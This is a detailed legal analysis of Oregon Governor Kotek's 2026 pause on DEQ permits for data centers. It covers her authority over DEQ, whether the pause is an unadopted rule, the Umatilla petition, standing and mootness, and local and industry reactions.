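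The plaintiffs then tried to add DEQ and the Environmental Quality Commission as defendants. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court refused in April 2021 because the changes would "dramatically alter" the case. The court also found that the changes neither fixed the standing problem nor stated a valid claim against the agencies.

Meanwhile, the commission adopted the Climate Protection Program, which limited emissions from oil and natural gas companies. The Oregon Court of Appeals struck the program down on procedural grounds in December 2023, finding that the commission "did not comply with the heightened disclosure requirements" for rules that affect holders of Title V permits, as quoted by Missoula Current. A DEQ spokesperson pointed out in OPB's *Oregon Court of Appeals finds state carbon reduction rules invalid* (2023) that the court had not decided whether the commission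 had the authority to adopt the program. The dispute over the program continues, according to OPB's *Oregon’s ambitious greenhouse gas reduction program faces a fresh legal challenge* (2026). More than six years after Brown's order, none of these rulings has settled whether a governor can tell DEQ what to do.

Wren treated the agencies' own authority as decisive, which could help or hurt Kotek. If DEQ has the power to hold back applications by itself, a mistake about the governor's authority might not matter. If it does not, Kotek's letter cannot give it that power. Wren also described the agencies in passing as "under the Governor's authority", which Kotek's lawyers would surely quote. But he was a trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow him, and he was not deciding who controls DEQ's director.

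Brown's order also differed from Kotek's in ways that make it easier to defend. Brown wanted agencies to use powers they already had, and the resulting program went through the commission's rulemaking process, with public notice and comment. Kotek told the director to stop work that the Legislature had assigned to DEQ, and her instruction took effect without a rule. The fuel companies in 2020 were also objecting to rules that did not exist yet, whereas a company with a finished draft permit can point to a specific decision it is waiting for. The Umatilla petition asks the judge to order DEQ itself to resume work, so it at least avoids the problem of seeking relief only against the governor.

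### The case for and against the October order

Neither side seems to have a court decision that directly addresses this question. Both therefore rely on their own readings of the statutes and the constitution, and a judge could reject any of them.

The best case for Kotek is that her letter was ordinary management of the executive branch. She can remove every commissioner without giving a reason, and they can remove the director, Feldon, just as freely. It would be odd if Kotek could replace them all for declining to pause permits but could not tell them she wanted a pause. On this view, Kotek stated her wishes as the elected head of the executive branch, and Feldon used her own authority to carry them out. The pause is temporary and denies no one a permit, and companies must still meet every environmental standard.

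The best argument against Kotek is that the Legislature gave the governor the power to choose and remove commissioners, but gave the commission the power to direct DEQ. This division has some practical value even if the governor usually gets her way. To dismiss commissioners over data centers, she would have to act openly and then submit their successors to the Senate. The commission must also normally hold a public hearing before it adopts a rule. Kotek avoided these steps by sending Feldon a letter, which she did not announce.

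The emergency laws add to the case against her. If a governor could give DEQ binding orders at any time, the Legislature would have had less reason to provide for "complete authority" over agencies in an emergency, or to specify when she can direct DEQ to stop a polluter. This inference is fairly strong but not conclusive, because emergency laws also let a governor set aside legal requirements, as Kotek did for the Port of Morrow, and nobody thinks she can do that without an emergency.

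On balance, the text favors Kotek's opponents on the narrow question of whether she can command the director, but winning on that question might not gain them much. Feldon could state in writing that she had considered the matter and decided on the pause herself. The commissioners could go further and adopt the pause as their own policy, and they might well agree to do so, since Kotek probably chose all five. Kotek's authority would then matter much less, but DEQ would still have to show that it may stop deciding one industry's applications. The constitutional ban on suspending laws also applies to the commission and the director as much as to the governor.

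## May an agency stop deciding one class of permit applications?

DEQ probably cannot hold back a whole industry's applications based only on an internal instruction. Oregon law treats most general agency policies as rules, which normally need public notice and comment, and nobody appears to have adopted one for the permit pause. It is less clear whether DEQ must decide an air or water permit application by a particular date, and federal law adds little to the state's duties.

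### Is the pause a rule?

The Administrative Procedures Act governs how Oregon agencies make rules and decisions. It defines a rule as "any agency directive, standard, regulation or statement of general applicability" that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy, or that describes an agency's procedures (ORS 183.310(9); Oregon Legislature, *Oregon Revised Statute*, 2025).

The pause fits that definition well. DEQ is an agency, and its staff are following a directive. The directive is general because it covers anyone who wants a permit for a new or expanding data center, including companies that have not applied yet, even if Amazon owns many of the projects on hold. It also sets a policy of waiting for possible reforms in 2027. And it changes DEQ's procedure, since staff normally take a draft permit through public comment to a decision but now stop partway for data centers.

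The Act's other main category is an order, an action directed to one or more named persons outside the agency. For example, DEQ issues an order when it grants a water permit under ORS 468B.050. The pause names no applicant, so it does not look like an order. The Oregon Court of Appeals (1979) has said that an action cannot be both an order and a rule.

DEQ's most obvious defense is the exception for internal management directives, which are instructions among officials or employees. The exception covers only directives that do not "substantially affect the interests of the public", which is hard to argue when the instruction keeps companies from building for months. Kotek's office also justified the pause by what the public wants, telling OPB that Oregonians "expect thoughtful, responsible decisions about data center development".

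The leading case on this exception, *Burke v. Children's Services Division* (Schwab, 1976), concerned a working mother of three who received public assistance. A state agency had decided to stop child care payments and treated its decision as internal. The Court of Appeals held that the decision was a rule requiring notice and a hearing, according to the official case notes in the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 183*, and that the trial judge should not have dismissed the suit.

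The court read the exception narrowly. It explained that internal directives affect people "solely in their capacities as members of the agency involved", a passage that reappears in the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Rogue Flyfishers, Inc. v. Water Policy Review Board*. An instruction to stop issuing permits to an industry would almost certainly fail that test, unlike an instruction about how DEQ staff fill in timesheets.

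Other agencies have lost on the same point. The case notes in the Oregon Legislature's *Definitions for chapter* include a decision about medical expenses in a welfare manual and another called *Gray Panthers*. In both, the court found a rule rather than an internal directive. DEQ could argue that these cases concerned public benefits, whereas a company applying for a permit has not yet shown that it qualifies for one. But the exception for internal directives depends on how a directive affects the public, not on whether anyone has a right to a payment.

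The precedent that best supports DEQ is a case United Parcel Service brought in 1976. The state transportation commission had consented to a truck route designated by the City of Portland, and the court held that this consent was not a rule. "Not every administrative action with public consequences is a rule," the court wrote, as quoted in *Rogue Flyfishers*. However, the commission was approving one city's plan, while DEQ is holding back every application of a certain kind.

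DEQ has used an internal management directive in air permitting before. According to Teverbaugh, it issued one in September 2025 to tell staff which facilities count as "existing" under Cleaner Air Oregon and so face less stringent requirements. That plainly matters to companies, so DEQ may read the exception more broadly than the courts do. But DEQ was telling staff how to apply a distinction the Legislature had already made between new and existing facilities, and the Legislature has not told DEQ to treat data centers separately.

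The Act also exempts "intra-agency memoranda", with no condition about the public's interests. DEQ could try to claim this exemption if its managers told staff about the pause in a memo. A court would probably reject the claim, because accepting it would let an agency avoid public notice for any policy by putting it in a memo, and would make the condition on internal directives pointless.

The exemption for "Executive orders of the Governor" is slightly more promising for the state. Kotek's letter is not a formal executive order, but the state could argue that it serves the same purpose. But the exemption covers what the governor issues, and DEQ's own practice of holding applications is arguably a separate action. After Governor Brown's 2020 climate order, the commission still adopted its emissions program through rulemaking.

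The fact that the pause is temporary doesn't help DEQ much either. The Act has a special procedure for temporary rules, so lawmakers evidently thought a policy lasting a few months could be a rule.

### What adopting a rule would involve

A rule is invalid unless the agency substantially complied with the procedure in ORS 183.335. For a rule pausing data center permits, the main steps would be:

1. DEQ emails notice to certain legislators at least 49 days before the rule takes effect. It notifies people on its mailing list at least 28 days ahead, and it publishes notice in the Secretary of State's bulletin at least 21 days ahead.
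2. With the notice, DEQ cites its legal authority, explains why the state needs the rule, lists the main documents it relied on and estimates the cost to state agencies, local governments and the public.
3. DEQ takes written comments, and the commission has a public hearing held. Most agencies must hold a hearing only if ten people ask for one, but ORS 468.020 requires one for all of the commission's ordinary rules.
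4. The commission adopts the rule, and DEQ files it with the Secretary of State and sends it to the Legislature's lawyers.

These steps would have required DEQ to publish its legal basis for the pause and the estimated cost to cities and counties. They would also have given local officials in eastern Oregon, who told OPB they felt blindsided, a chance to comment first. The burden on DEQ would have been fairly light. An agency does not even need an evidentiary record to support a rule unless another statute requires one.

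An ordinary rule would not have taken very long to adopt. If DEQ had given notice on 9 October, a rule could have taken effect as early as 27 November. Any interested person could have asked for a postponement, which must last 21 to 90 days and would have moved that date to between 18 December and 25 February. Even with the longest postponement, the rule could have covered the last four months of the pause if the commission had acted promptly.

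### The 180-day limit on temporary rules

An agency can also adopt a temporary rule without advance notice or a hearing. It must first find that failing to act promptly would cause "serious prejudice" to the public interest or to the parties, and it must give specific reasons. The rule can last no more than 180 days. According to a checklist from the Oregon State Archives, which handles the filing of agency rules, that period starts the day the rule takes effect.

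A temporary rule could not cover the whole permit pause, which runs for 265 days, from 9 October 2026 to 1 July 2027. A rule that took effect on 9 October would have expired on 7 April, 85 days before the pause ends. One that takes effect on 2 January could last until 1 July, but it would start 85 days after the pause began.

DEQ could have combined the two procedures, because the Act expressly allows an agency to follow a temporary rule with an identical ordinary one. The Act does not mention following it with a second temporary rule. To avoid a gap after 7 April, DEQ would have had to send the 49-day notice by 17 February.

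It would also have needed a convincing reason to skip notice at the start. The state could argue that companies would rush to get permits before the Legislature acted, and that each permit could commit the state to another campus under the old standards. Loyd's figures give this argument some support. DEQ permitted about 630 megawatts of backup generators in 2025 and roughly 450 more by the end of July 2026. But the total has grown every year since 2018, so it is not obvious why a pause was urgent in October.

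Neither DEQ nor the commission appears to have adopted a temporary or ordinary rule on the pause, and press accounts mention none. The Umatilla petition relies on the absence of a rule. Its lawyers argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule, so the department should keep judging applications on their merits, OPB reported. DEQ's spokesperson cited the governor's order rather than a rule when he explained why staff stop work.

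An agency can sometimes correct a defective rule by amending what it filed. That would not help DEQ here if it has filed nothing.

### Does DEQ have to decide?

Even if the commission adopted the pause as a rule, the rule would have to be consistent with the permit statutes. ORS 468.065, the general section on permits, uses "shall" many times but never to require DEQ to decide an application. Applications "shall be made" in the form DEQ prescribes, a fee "shall accompany" them, and any permit DEQ issues "shall specify its duration". The section also sets no deadline for a decision.

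The Legislature has written a clearer duty to decide for hazardous waste permits. Under *ORS § 466.145*, once DEQ has reviewed an application for a hazardous waste treatment site, it "shall decide whether or not to issue the permit". A judge could infer that lawmakers meant to leave DEQ more freedom with air and water permits.

That inference is reasonable but not very strong. The fees under ORS 468.065 are generally based on DEQ's expected costs, including the cost "of issuing or denying the requested permit". DEQ may also ask for information it needs to determine an applicant's eligibility. These provisions imply that DEQ will eventually grant or deny the permit based on the application. ORS 468.045 also requires the director to administer the environmental laws. It would be odd if she could take a company's fee and never decide on its application.

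The grounds for refusing a permit support the same reading because they all concern the applicant's conduct, not its industry. The state can reply that the statute does not expressly limit DEQ to these grounds, and that DEQ has not refused anyone a permit. But a refused applicant can demand a formal hearing, so the longer DEQ delays a decision, the more the delay looks like a refusal without that right.

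ORS 468A.055, in the air quality chapter, could also help applicants. It lets the commission require notice before anyone builds certain new sources of air pollution. If the state issues no order within 60 days of receiving the plans, construction may generally proceed unless federal law prohibits it. If a data center company relied on this provision, DEQ would answer that ORS 468A.045 separately forbids building without a required permit, and that the lack of an order cannot replace the permit. DEQ is probably right, but the 60-day limit suggests that the Legislature did not want builders to wait indefinitely.

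### Deadlines and targets in DEQ's rules

Some of DEQ's rules set firm deadlines, but apparently not for the permit that data centers usually need. For a type of letter permit used in the Portland area, DEQ "will grant or deny" a complete application within 45 days (*Or. Admin. Code § 340-242-0380*). For major-source permits, *OAR 340-218-0120* treats an application as complete after 60 days unless DEQ asks for more information or tells the applicant that something is missing. It also sets deadlines for final action. Oregon's data centers have all kept themselves below the major-source threshold, so those limits don't apply to them.

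They hold Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permits instead. The rule on applying for these, Oregon DEQ's *OAR 340-216-0040*, also sets lead times, but these apply to the applicant. A company must apply to renew a standard permit 180 days before it expires. For a modification, it must consider the same lead time so that DEQ has "adequate time to process the application". This wording implies that DEQ will process the application, but the rule sets no deadline for a decision.

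Some projects, however, also go through new source review, a separate set of requirements for adding significant new emissions. The application rule refers to procedures for those projects, which may include time limits. A company that wanted to prove DEQ had missed a deadline would need to check those procedures.

The 80% figure Teverbaugh gave legislators is a performance target for the share of permits that are up to date. DEQ was missing the target for minor-source permits and missing it by much more for Title V permits, only 45% of which were current. Legislators may criticize an agency for missing a target, but the miss does not give an individual applicant a right to a decision.

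### What federal law adds

Most of the Clean Air Act's firm deadlines apply to major sources. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 45 days to object to a proposed Title V permit. For minor sources, the Act requires each state to have a permit program but largely leaves the timing to the state.

Oregon's minor-source program is part of its implementation plan, the state air rules that EPA has approved. Those rules are enforceable under federal law, and the state cannot change them on its own. The plan includes the 45-day deadline for letter permits. If it contained a similar deadline for standard air permits, the pause could violate federal law as well as state law.

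Opponents could also argue that refusing to process one industry's applications changes the plan without EPA's approval. This argument seems weak because companies still need permits and must meet every emission limit, and the pause does not allow anyone to pollute more. The federal requirement exists to keep the air clean, so EPA would have little reason to object.

The Clean Water Act seems to add even less. Oregon issues National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System permits with EPA's approval. Federal regulations generally require a new discharger to apply at least 180 days before it starts discharging, but they do not seem to set a general deadline for the state to decide. Water Pollution Control Facilities permits come under state law.

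A city whose permit renewal is on hold can keep treating sewage under its existing permit. Under ORS 183.430, if the holder applied for renewal on time, a permit generally stays in force past its expiry date until the agency makes a decision. During the pause, however, the city cannot get a permit change that would let it take more wastewater from data centers.

### Priorities, time limits and unfinished drafts

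The state's best general argument is that every agency has to decide what to work on first. DEQ's director can assign and reassign staff. ORS 468.073 also forbids DEQ to change its "processing priorities or schedules" because DEQ expects an applicant to pay for faster service. Lawmakers would have had little reason to forbid this if DEQ had no power to set priorities.

DEQ has prioritized a class of applications before. In December 2025, Feldon told the commission about an order to "accelerate and prioritize" permits for solar and wind projects that needed to start construction by 4 July 2026 to qualify for federal tax credits. DEQ can presumably also leave data center applications until last.

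But an application at the back of the line still gets a decision once staff finish the others. During the pause, DEQ will not decide a data center application even if its staff have no other work. The order on solar and wind also told agencies to take steps "authorized by existing statutes" and asked them to do their statutory work faster. An agency needs a better reason to stop that work than to speed it up.

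DEQ's continued work on draft permits further weakens the argument about priorities. Its staff still spend time writing drafts for data centers, and have stopped only the final steps of handling public comments and deciding on the permits. The pause may therefore free very few people to work on other permits.

The continued drafting does help the state in another way, because it limits the harm to companies whose applications are at an early stage and lets DEQ say that it is still processing applications. It does not help a company whose draft permit has already been out for comment, as Amazon's had in Boardman.

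New York's order, by contrast, seems to pause only applications that the state's regulator had not deemed complete before the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting*. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a broader pause that includes approvals that were "pending or incomplete". If Greenberg Traurig is right, an application as far along as Amazon's would probably have gone ahead in New York. New York's order is also limited to discretionary approvals, which makes it easier to reconcile with any duty to issue a permit to an applicant who qualifies.

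The time limit is probably the state's second-best argument. DEQ has taken years over other applications, so a court may be reluctant to find a nine-month delay with a fixed end date unlawful. But those applicants were presumably waiting because DEQ was busy or needed more information, while a data center company with a finished application is waiting because the state might change the law. The pause could also last longer than nine months, since the governor could ask for an extension if the Legislature had not finished by July.

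None of these arguments fully justifies treating all data centers alike. A company that fits its generators with every available pollution control waits just as long as one that installs none, wherever it plans to build. Loyd counted 16 permitted campuses around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, 16 in Hillsboro, four around Bend and Prineville, and three in The Dalles. DEQ might have had a good environmental reason to stop and study the combined exhaust of 16 campuses in one area, but that reason would be much harder to apply to a single new campus far from any other.

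A pause based on such a study would be easier to defend because it would concern air quality, which the Legislature told DEQ to protect. Kotek's stated reason was to allow time for recommendations and possible reforms. That is a sensible reason for the Legislature to pass a temporary ban, but it has little to do with whether a particular applicant qualifies for a permit under current law.

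## What does the Umatilla petition argue, and where does it stand?

On 11 November 2026, 33 days after Kotek's letter, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked an Oregon circuit court, a state trial court, to order DEQ to resume processing permit applications from data centers. In November, DEQ declined to comment on the petition. As of 6 December, no news outlet appeared to have reported a hearing, a ruling or a formal response from the state.

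### The claims and the $1.2 billion

According to OPB, the attorneys for the city and county argue that Kotek overstepped her authority with the pause, which they call a "categorical suspension". They also argue that because she changed none of DEQ's rules, the department must keep judging each application on its merits.

The argument about the rules could succeed even if the one about Kotek's authority failed, because a judge could find that she may instruct DEQ's director but that her instruction does not excuse the department from following its own rules. The phrase "categorical suspension" also echoes the constitutional clause that lets only the Legislature authorize the suspension of laws, although OPB's account does not mention that clause.

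The attorneys warn that the pause could drive away more than $1.2 billion in "additional private investment" that companies are negotiating with the city and county. Most of that money would go into the companies' own projects rather than to local government. In October the city estimated that it would lose $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure improvements, along with other contributions from data centers.

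These deals are still under negotiation, and a company that has not settled its terms may not have applied to DEQ yet, so the pause might delay it little or not at all. The attorneys can reply that a company choosing between Oregon and another state will not sign a deal while Oregon is refusing permits. That is plausible, but some of the uncertainty is about what the Legislature might do in 2027, which a judge can't resolve.

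The city and county may also find the $1.2 billion figure hard to prove in public. Oregon Rural Action announced in November, after a series of records requests, that both had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. The agreements stay in effect for five years after a party ends them. OPB does not name the companies behind the figure, but if Amazon is one of them, the city and county might need Amazon's consent or a court order to show a judge the details.

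### Four ways to challenge the pause

OPB's report does not give the case number, the county where the petitioners filed, or the statute they used. Their request suggests they used ORS 183.490, a section of Oregon's Administrative Procedures Act that lets a court compel an agency to act if the agency has "unlawfully refused to act or make a decision" or has "unreasonably delayed" doing so. Public.Law's *ORS 183.490* reprints the section's text.

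There are three other main routes, and a petition can combine some of them.

| Route | Who may sue | Where | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelling an agency to act (ORS 183.490) | A person whom the agency's inaction harms | Circuit court in Marion County or the petitioner's home county | That the agency act or decide |
| Review of an agency order (ORS 183.484) | A person "adversely affected or aggrieved" by the order, or a party to the agency's proceeding | The same circuit courts | That the agency reconsider or do what the law requires; the court can also set the order aside |
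| Mandamus (ORS chapter 34) | A person with a direct interest in the official's duty | Usually the circuit court where the official works; the Oregon Supreme Court can also take a case | That the official perform a clear legal duty |
| Challenge to a rule (ORS 183.400) | Any person | Oregon Court of Appeals | A declaration that the rule is invalid |

Review of an order is a poor fit because the pause names no applicant and so does not look like an order. A preliminary statement that leaves the agency free to consider the matter further is also not a final order, and DEQ can still consider every application in July. If the letter were an order, a petitioner would have 60 days to challenge it from the date the agency served it, according to the text of ORS 183.484 published by FindLaw. Counted from 9 October, that period ends on 8 December. But no applicant is known to have been formally served,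 so the 60 days may never have started.

Mandamus is an older procedure in which a court orders an official to carry out a duty. A court grants it only when the petitioner has no other adequate remedy, and ORS 183.490 probably provides one. In *Mongelli* (1987) and *Scovell v. Goldschmidt* (1991), the Court of Appeals held that people with a remedy under the Act could not get mandamus, even if they had tried that remedy and lost. A separate suit asking a judge to declare the pause unlawful would face a similar problem. The Oregon Legislature's official case notes cite *FOPPO v. County of Marion* for the principle that the Act's review procedures are exclusive.

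A rule challenge would make better use of the evidence that the pause is a rule DEQ never adopted. It would also avoid any argument over who may sue, because the statute allows "any person" to bring one, and the Oregon Supreme Court upheld that broad access in *Kellas v. Department of Corrections* (2006). But the Court of Appeals mostly considers only the text of the rule, the statutes authorizing it and the documents from its adoption, and DEQ has published no text of the pause and no adoption documents.

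This may explain why the Umatilla attorneys argue that DEQ's existing rules never changed, a claim a circuit judge can accept without ruling on the validity of a rule. If they had asked the judge to strike down the pause as an invalid rule, the state could have answered that they were in the wrong court. They could still file a separate petition in the Court of Appeals.

### Refusal or delay?

Under ORS 183.490, the city and county must show that DEQ has unlawfully refused to decide or has unreasonably delayed. Neither will be easy to prove, since the general permit statute sets no deadline and does not explicitly require DEQ to decide.

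The state could respond that DEQ has refused nothing, because its staff are still drafting permits, but this argument is weaker under the section's current wording than it would have been in 1976. *Bay River, Inc. v. Environmental Quality Com'n*, a Court of Appeals decision from that year reprinted by Justia, quotes an earlier version that covered an agency that had "unlawfully refused to act". The Legislature amended the section in 1979, and it now also covers an agency that refuses to "make a decision". DEQ is drafting permits but withholding decisions on them, so the newer wording fits the pause rather well.

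*Mendieta v. Division of State Lands*, a case about state grazing land, is more helpful to the state. According to the Oregon Court of Appeals (1997), the agency approved extensions of a year or less for expiring leases while it prepared a new leasing policy. The plaintiffs wanted 20-year terms under the existing policy. In one suit, they sought a declaration, review of an order and an order compelling the agency to act. Public.Law's notes cite the case for the rule that ORS 183.490 does not let a court make an agency change an action it has already taken.

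Kotek's lawyers could argue that DEQ has also acted, by adopting a pause, and that the petitioners simply want a different action. I expect this argument would be hard to win.

The leaseholders in *Mendieta* got leases, though shorter ones than they wanted, while a data center company with a finished draft permit gets no answer.

Oregon courts have given little guidance on when a delay becomes unreasonable. None of the decisions in Public.Law's notes on the section sets a number of months. A case is simpler when a statute sets a deadline. In *Benzinger* (1991), Presiding Judge Richardson described a claim by an injured worker who relied on a law giving the state 15 days to process his request. The Umatilla attorneys have no comparable deadline for the standard air permits that data centers use.

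Missed deadlines were also central to a recent federal case in Oregon. In August 2026 a judge halted a US Defense Department freeze on wind projects, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*. The judge found that renewable energy groups and environmental nonprofits would probably succeed in showing that the department had violated its deadlines for reviewing the projects' effect on military readiness. The case shows that a judge may halt a blanket freeze before a full trial, but it arose under federal law, and the plaintiffs could cite review deadlines.

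The claim that DEQ refused to rule therefore looks stronger than the claim that it delayed, because the agency has decided in advance not to rule on any data center's application before July, no matter how complete the application is.

### Can a city and a county sue over other people's permits?

Local governments can use the Administrative Procedures Act because the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute Chapter 183* (2025) defines a "person" to include a "governmental subdivision". Standing is the harder issue, since the city and county must also show that the pause harms them. Under the usual test in Public.Law's *Judicial review of agency orders*, a person challenging an order must be "adversely affected or aggrieved". A petition under ORS 183.490 follows the same form.

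In a 1991 case brought by the animal rights group PETA, the Oregon Supreme Court explained that a person can be aggrieved in any of three ways:

- The government's action directly injures a substantial interest of theirs.
- They seek to further an interest that the Legislature expressly wanted the agency to consider.
- They have enough of a personal stake in the result to make the dispute a real one.

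The state can argue that any injury to the city is indirect. DEQ withholds a permit from a company, the company does not build, and the city misses out on taxes it has never received. Umatilla's city manager, Dave Stockdale, anticipated part of this objection in an October report to the council, quoted by OPB, in which he wrote that the city should not have to wait "until investments are abandoned, jobs are lost". A judge may well agree that the city can sue before it loses revenue, but would probably still want evidence that a particular project is at risk.

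Lawmakers also probably did not want DEQ to consider a city's tax revenue when it issues air permits. But the policy statement in Oregon's air quality law mentions "the overall public welfare of the state", which the attorneys could cite to argue otherwise.

The city has a more direct interest in its sewers, since the pause also covers some city wastewater permits and Umatilla takes water from data centers. Its standing should be fairly secure if it has its own application on hold, but OPB's account does not mention one.

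Groups do sue DEQ over permits they did not apply for themselves. *Environmental groups take Oregon to court over renewable diesel refinery* (Figueroa, 2025) reported that Columbia Riverkeeper, the Northwest Environmental Defense Center and two local people had challenged DEQ's water quality certification for a $2.5 billion refinery and asked the Multnomah County Circuit Court to send the certification back to the department. But those plaintiffs wanted DEQ to protect the river better, which is closer to the purpose of the law than a city's wish for investment.

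The city and county may have one advantage over Amazon because they are not the permit applicants. In *Bay River*, a company wanted to use underground sewage disposal. The Court of Appeals held that the circuit court could not review DEQ's decision because the company could get a formal hearing at the agency, where experts would have discussed matters such as soil drainage. The state might try the same argument against Amazon if a judge treated the pause as a refusal of its permit. The argument would be harder to use against the city and county, which have no permit refusal to contest.

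### Processing, but not approval

Even if the petitioners win, the judge almost certainly cannot grant Amazon or anyone else a permit. *Bay River* is again the main authority. According to Public.Law's summary of the decision, a court in an unreasonable-delay case can only order the agency to proceed "with greater alacrity". DEQ would still decide whether each data center met the standards.

ORS 183.490 has no remedy like the one Oregon gives applicants when a county misses its deadline for a land-use decision. Those applicants can ask a court to order the approval itself. Under Public.Law's *ORS 215.429*, the court must grant the request unless the county or another party proves that approval would violate the local plan or land-use regulations.

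A judge who reviewed the pause as an order would have somewhat broader powers. Public.Law's *ORS 183.486* allows "ancillary relief" to repair the effects of official action "wrongfully taken or withheld", but the Court of Appeals has held that this does not include tort damages. The petitioners therefore have little prospect of recovering lost investment from the state through this case, though the $1.2 billion is useful as evidence of harm.

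An order to resume processing would most affect applications that have reached the public comment stage. One of these, Amazon's in Boardman, is outside both petitioners' territory. A judge could lift the pause for everyone or only for projects in Umatilla County. OPB described the request in general terms, as an order to begin processing data center applications again, which would presumably include Amazon's.

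DEQ would still have to read the comments, hold any hearing and make its decision. If the order came in spring, the department could work at its usual pace and have issued few permits by July. The petitioners would then have to return to court and show that this new delay was unreasonable too.

### What happens if the pause ends first?

The pause ends on 1 July 2027, less than eight months after the petitioners filed. If the case moves about as fast as the 2020 suit over Governor Brown's climate order, the trial court would rule in February or March, and an appeal could easily last past July.

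Once DEQ starts deciding applications again, a court order to do so would have no practical effect, and the state could ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. The same could happen earlier if Kotek withdrew her letter or the Legislature passed its own moratorium.

But an Oregon statute, ORS 14.175, lets a court rule on a public body's action even after it has stopped affecting the person who sued. That person must have had standing when the suit began, the government must be able to repeat the action, and similar actions must be likely to escape court review. Even if these conditions are met, the court may decline to rule.

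Umatilla would have a good case under that statute. Kotek or a later governor could order another pause, and one lasting nine months would probably end before the appeals did. In *Eastern Oregon Mining Association v. Department of Environmental Quality* (2016), the Oregon Supreme Court let miners continue challenging an expired DEQ permit, even though that permit had lasted for years. Standing would matter even more at this stage, because the exception covers only parties who were entitled to sue in the first place.

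A ruling after July would not bring back a lost investment, but it could establish whether future governors may stop an industry's permits by letter. That may matter more to the petitioners than a few weeks of permit processing in June.

### Other lawsuits

As of 6 December 2026, news searches found no lawsuit by Amazon over the pause. OPB's coverage of the dispute mentions none by another developer, a trade group or the federal government.

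Amazon would have the easiest time showing standing, since DEQ has already taken comments on its draft permit in Boardman. It could sue under ORS 183.490, or argue that the pause amounts to a refusal and that DEQ owes it a hearing. OregonLaws' *Jurisdiction for review of orders other than contested cases* cites *Buena Dairy Associates* (1976) for the point that a circuit court can hear a claim that an agency should have held a formal hearing. Amazon has not explained why it has not gone to court. It may prefer to let local governments argue the case, or to avoid a dispute with the department that will decide its permits in July.

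A separate Oregon lawsuit challenges tax breaks for new data centers in Hillsboro. The land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon and several local residents, including a Hillsboro city councilor, filed it in June 2026, months before the pause. They complained that developers were receiving tens of millions of dollars a year "without oversight from elected officials", according to OPB's *hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (2026). A ruling could make Hillsboro less attractive to developers, but it would not decide whether DEQ may withhold their permits.

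## Who supports and who opposes the pause?

The main opponents of the pause are Amazon and local governments in eastern and central Oregon, where many of the state's largest data centers are. Environmental groups support it but want a longer ban, and officials in Hillsboro favor slowing the industry down. In polls taken before Kotek's letter, about two-thirds of Oregon voters favored some kind of temporary halt.

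### Umatilla's emergency declaration

On 20 October, eleven days after the letter, the Umatilla City Council declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss". According to OPB, councilors hoped the declaration would help get Kotek to reverse her decision, rally other data center communities or lead to further legal action. The city went to court three weeks later.

Umatilla officials estimated that the pause would cost the city $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure, all expected from future projects. Developers would pay for the infrastructure, and that work could be cancelled, according to Megaw (2026) in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief*. The city also warned of delayed revenue for the county and for the local school, fire and hospital districts. Megaw noted that the city does not face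 an immediate budget shortfall.

The tax loss depends on how long the projects are delayed. At the city's rate, a nine-month delay would cost a little under $2 million. The city says the effects could last two years or longer, which would mean at least $5 million. Of the four data center projects under way in Umatilla, one is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is halfway, and two are still under contract. Since DEQ is still drafting permits, the less advanced projects may lose little time unless their developers give up on Oregon. Megaw names no developer that has done so.

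The city also expects developers to help pay for property tax relief tied to a voter-approved police station bond. That relief is probably small for each household. The City of Umatilla said large companies, including Amazon Web Services and the data center operator Sabey, would pay 93.5% of the cost of the $19.8 million, 20-year bond through property taxes. It estimated the average tax rate at $0.27 per $1,000 of assessed value, or $54 a year on a home assessed at $200,000. The pause does not affect the taxes companies pay on their existing buildings.

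Few people attended the council meeting. Two raised concerns about data centers, and a third supported the declaration. Mary Cahill, a resident, wondered whether the town had come to rely too much on the industry's money. City staff answered that data centers bring in revenue rather than cost the city money. That does not really address her concern, because a city that counts on the next data center to pay for its water system is exposed to changes in state policy or Amazon's plans.

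Officials from other local governments in eastern and central Oregon told OPB they felt blindsided by the letter and were worried about revenue. Umatilla County's commissioners voted unanimously to seek legal guidance, and the county then joined the city's petition. Morrow County, where Amazon wants to build its Boardman facility, is not a petitioner.

### Amazon's objections

Shannon Kellogg, a vice president for public policy at Amazon Web Services, said the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of onsite operational jobs" and halt billions of dollars in investment, as quoted in The Corvallis Advocate. Kellogg added that it would hurt small businesses and many communities' revenue.

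By Amazon's account, most of the jobs at risk are in construction. Those jobs end when a campus is finished, and a nine-month pause would delay many of them rather than eliminate them, provided Amazon still builds in Oregon afterward. The delay would still hurt an electrician who expected to work in Boardman this winter. Amazon could also move the investment to another state, and Oregon would then lose the permanent jobs too.

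The state has not published a good estimate of its own to compare with Amazon's. Kotek's Advisory Committee was supposed to produce a cost-benefit analysis of data centers, but in mid-September it instead issued a 20-page report of "preliminary learnings and questions", according to The Corvallis Advocate. Kotek therefore ordered the pause without the analysis, which might have shown whether the benefits of pausing were worth the lost work.

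Kellogg also complained that Kotek had acted "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement" of the affected workers, businesses and municipalities, OPB reported. This criticism seems fair, because local officials were also surprised and the public learned of the letter from an advocacy group.

Amazon did, however, have access to people in government and chances to argue against a moratorium in general, though this did not amount to consultation on the permit pause. Kotek publicly called for a moratorium on 8 September, and two Amazon executives, Sheena Sharma and Courtney Lee, made the case for data centers to legislators at a hearing that month. The company has courted Oregon officials for much of the past 15 years, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). In July 2023, for example, an Amazon representative offered to introduce Sharma and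 Lee to Kelly Doherty, who had joined the Port of Morrow's commission less than a month before. In October 2026, as public opinion turned against data centers, Amazon pledged $1 billion.

### Groups that want a longer ban

Oregon Rural Action, Food & Water Watch and Columbia Riverkeeper, which organized the September rally at the Capitol, want a longer halt than Kotek has ordered, News From The States reported. Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action said pausing permits was not enough and that Oregon needed new laws. He hopes legislators will use the time to regulate data centers' water and electricity use and to address secrecy.

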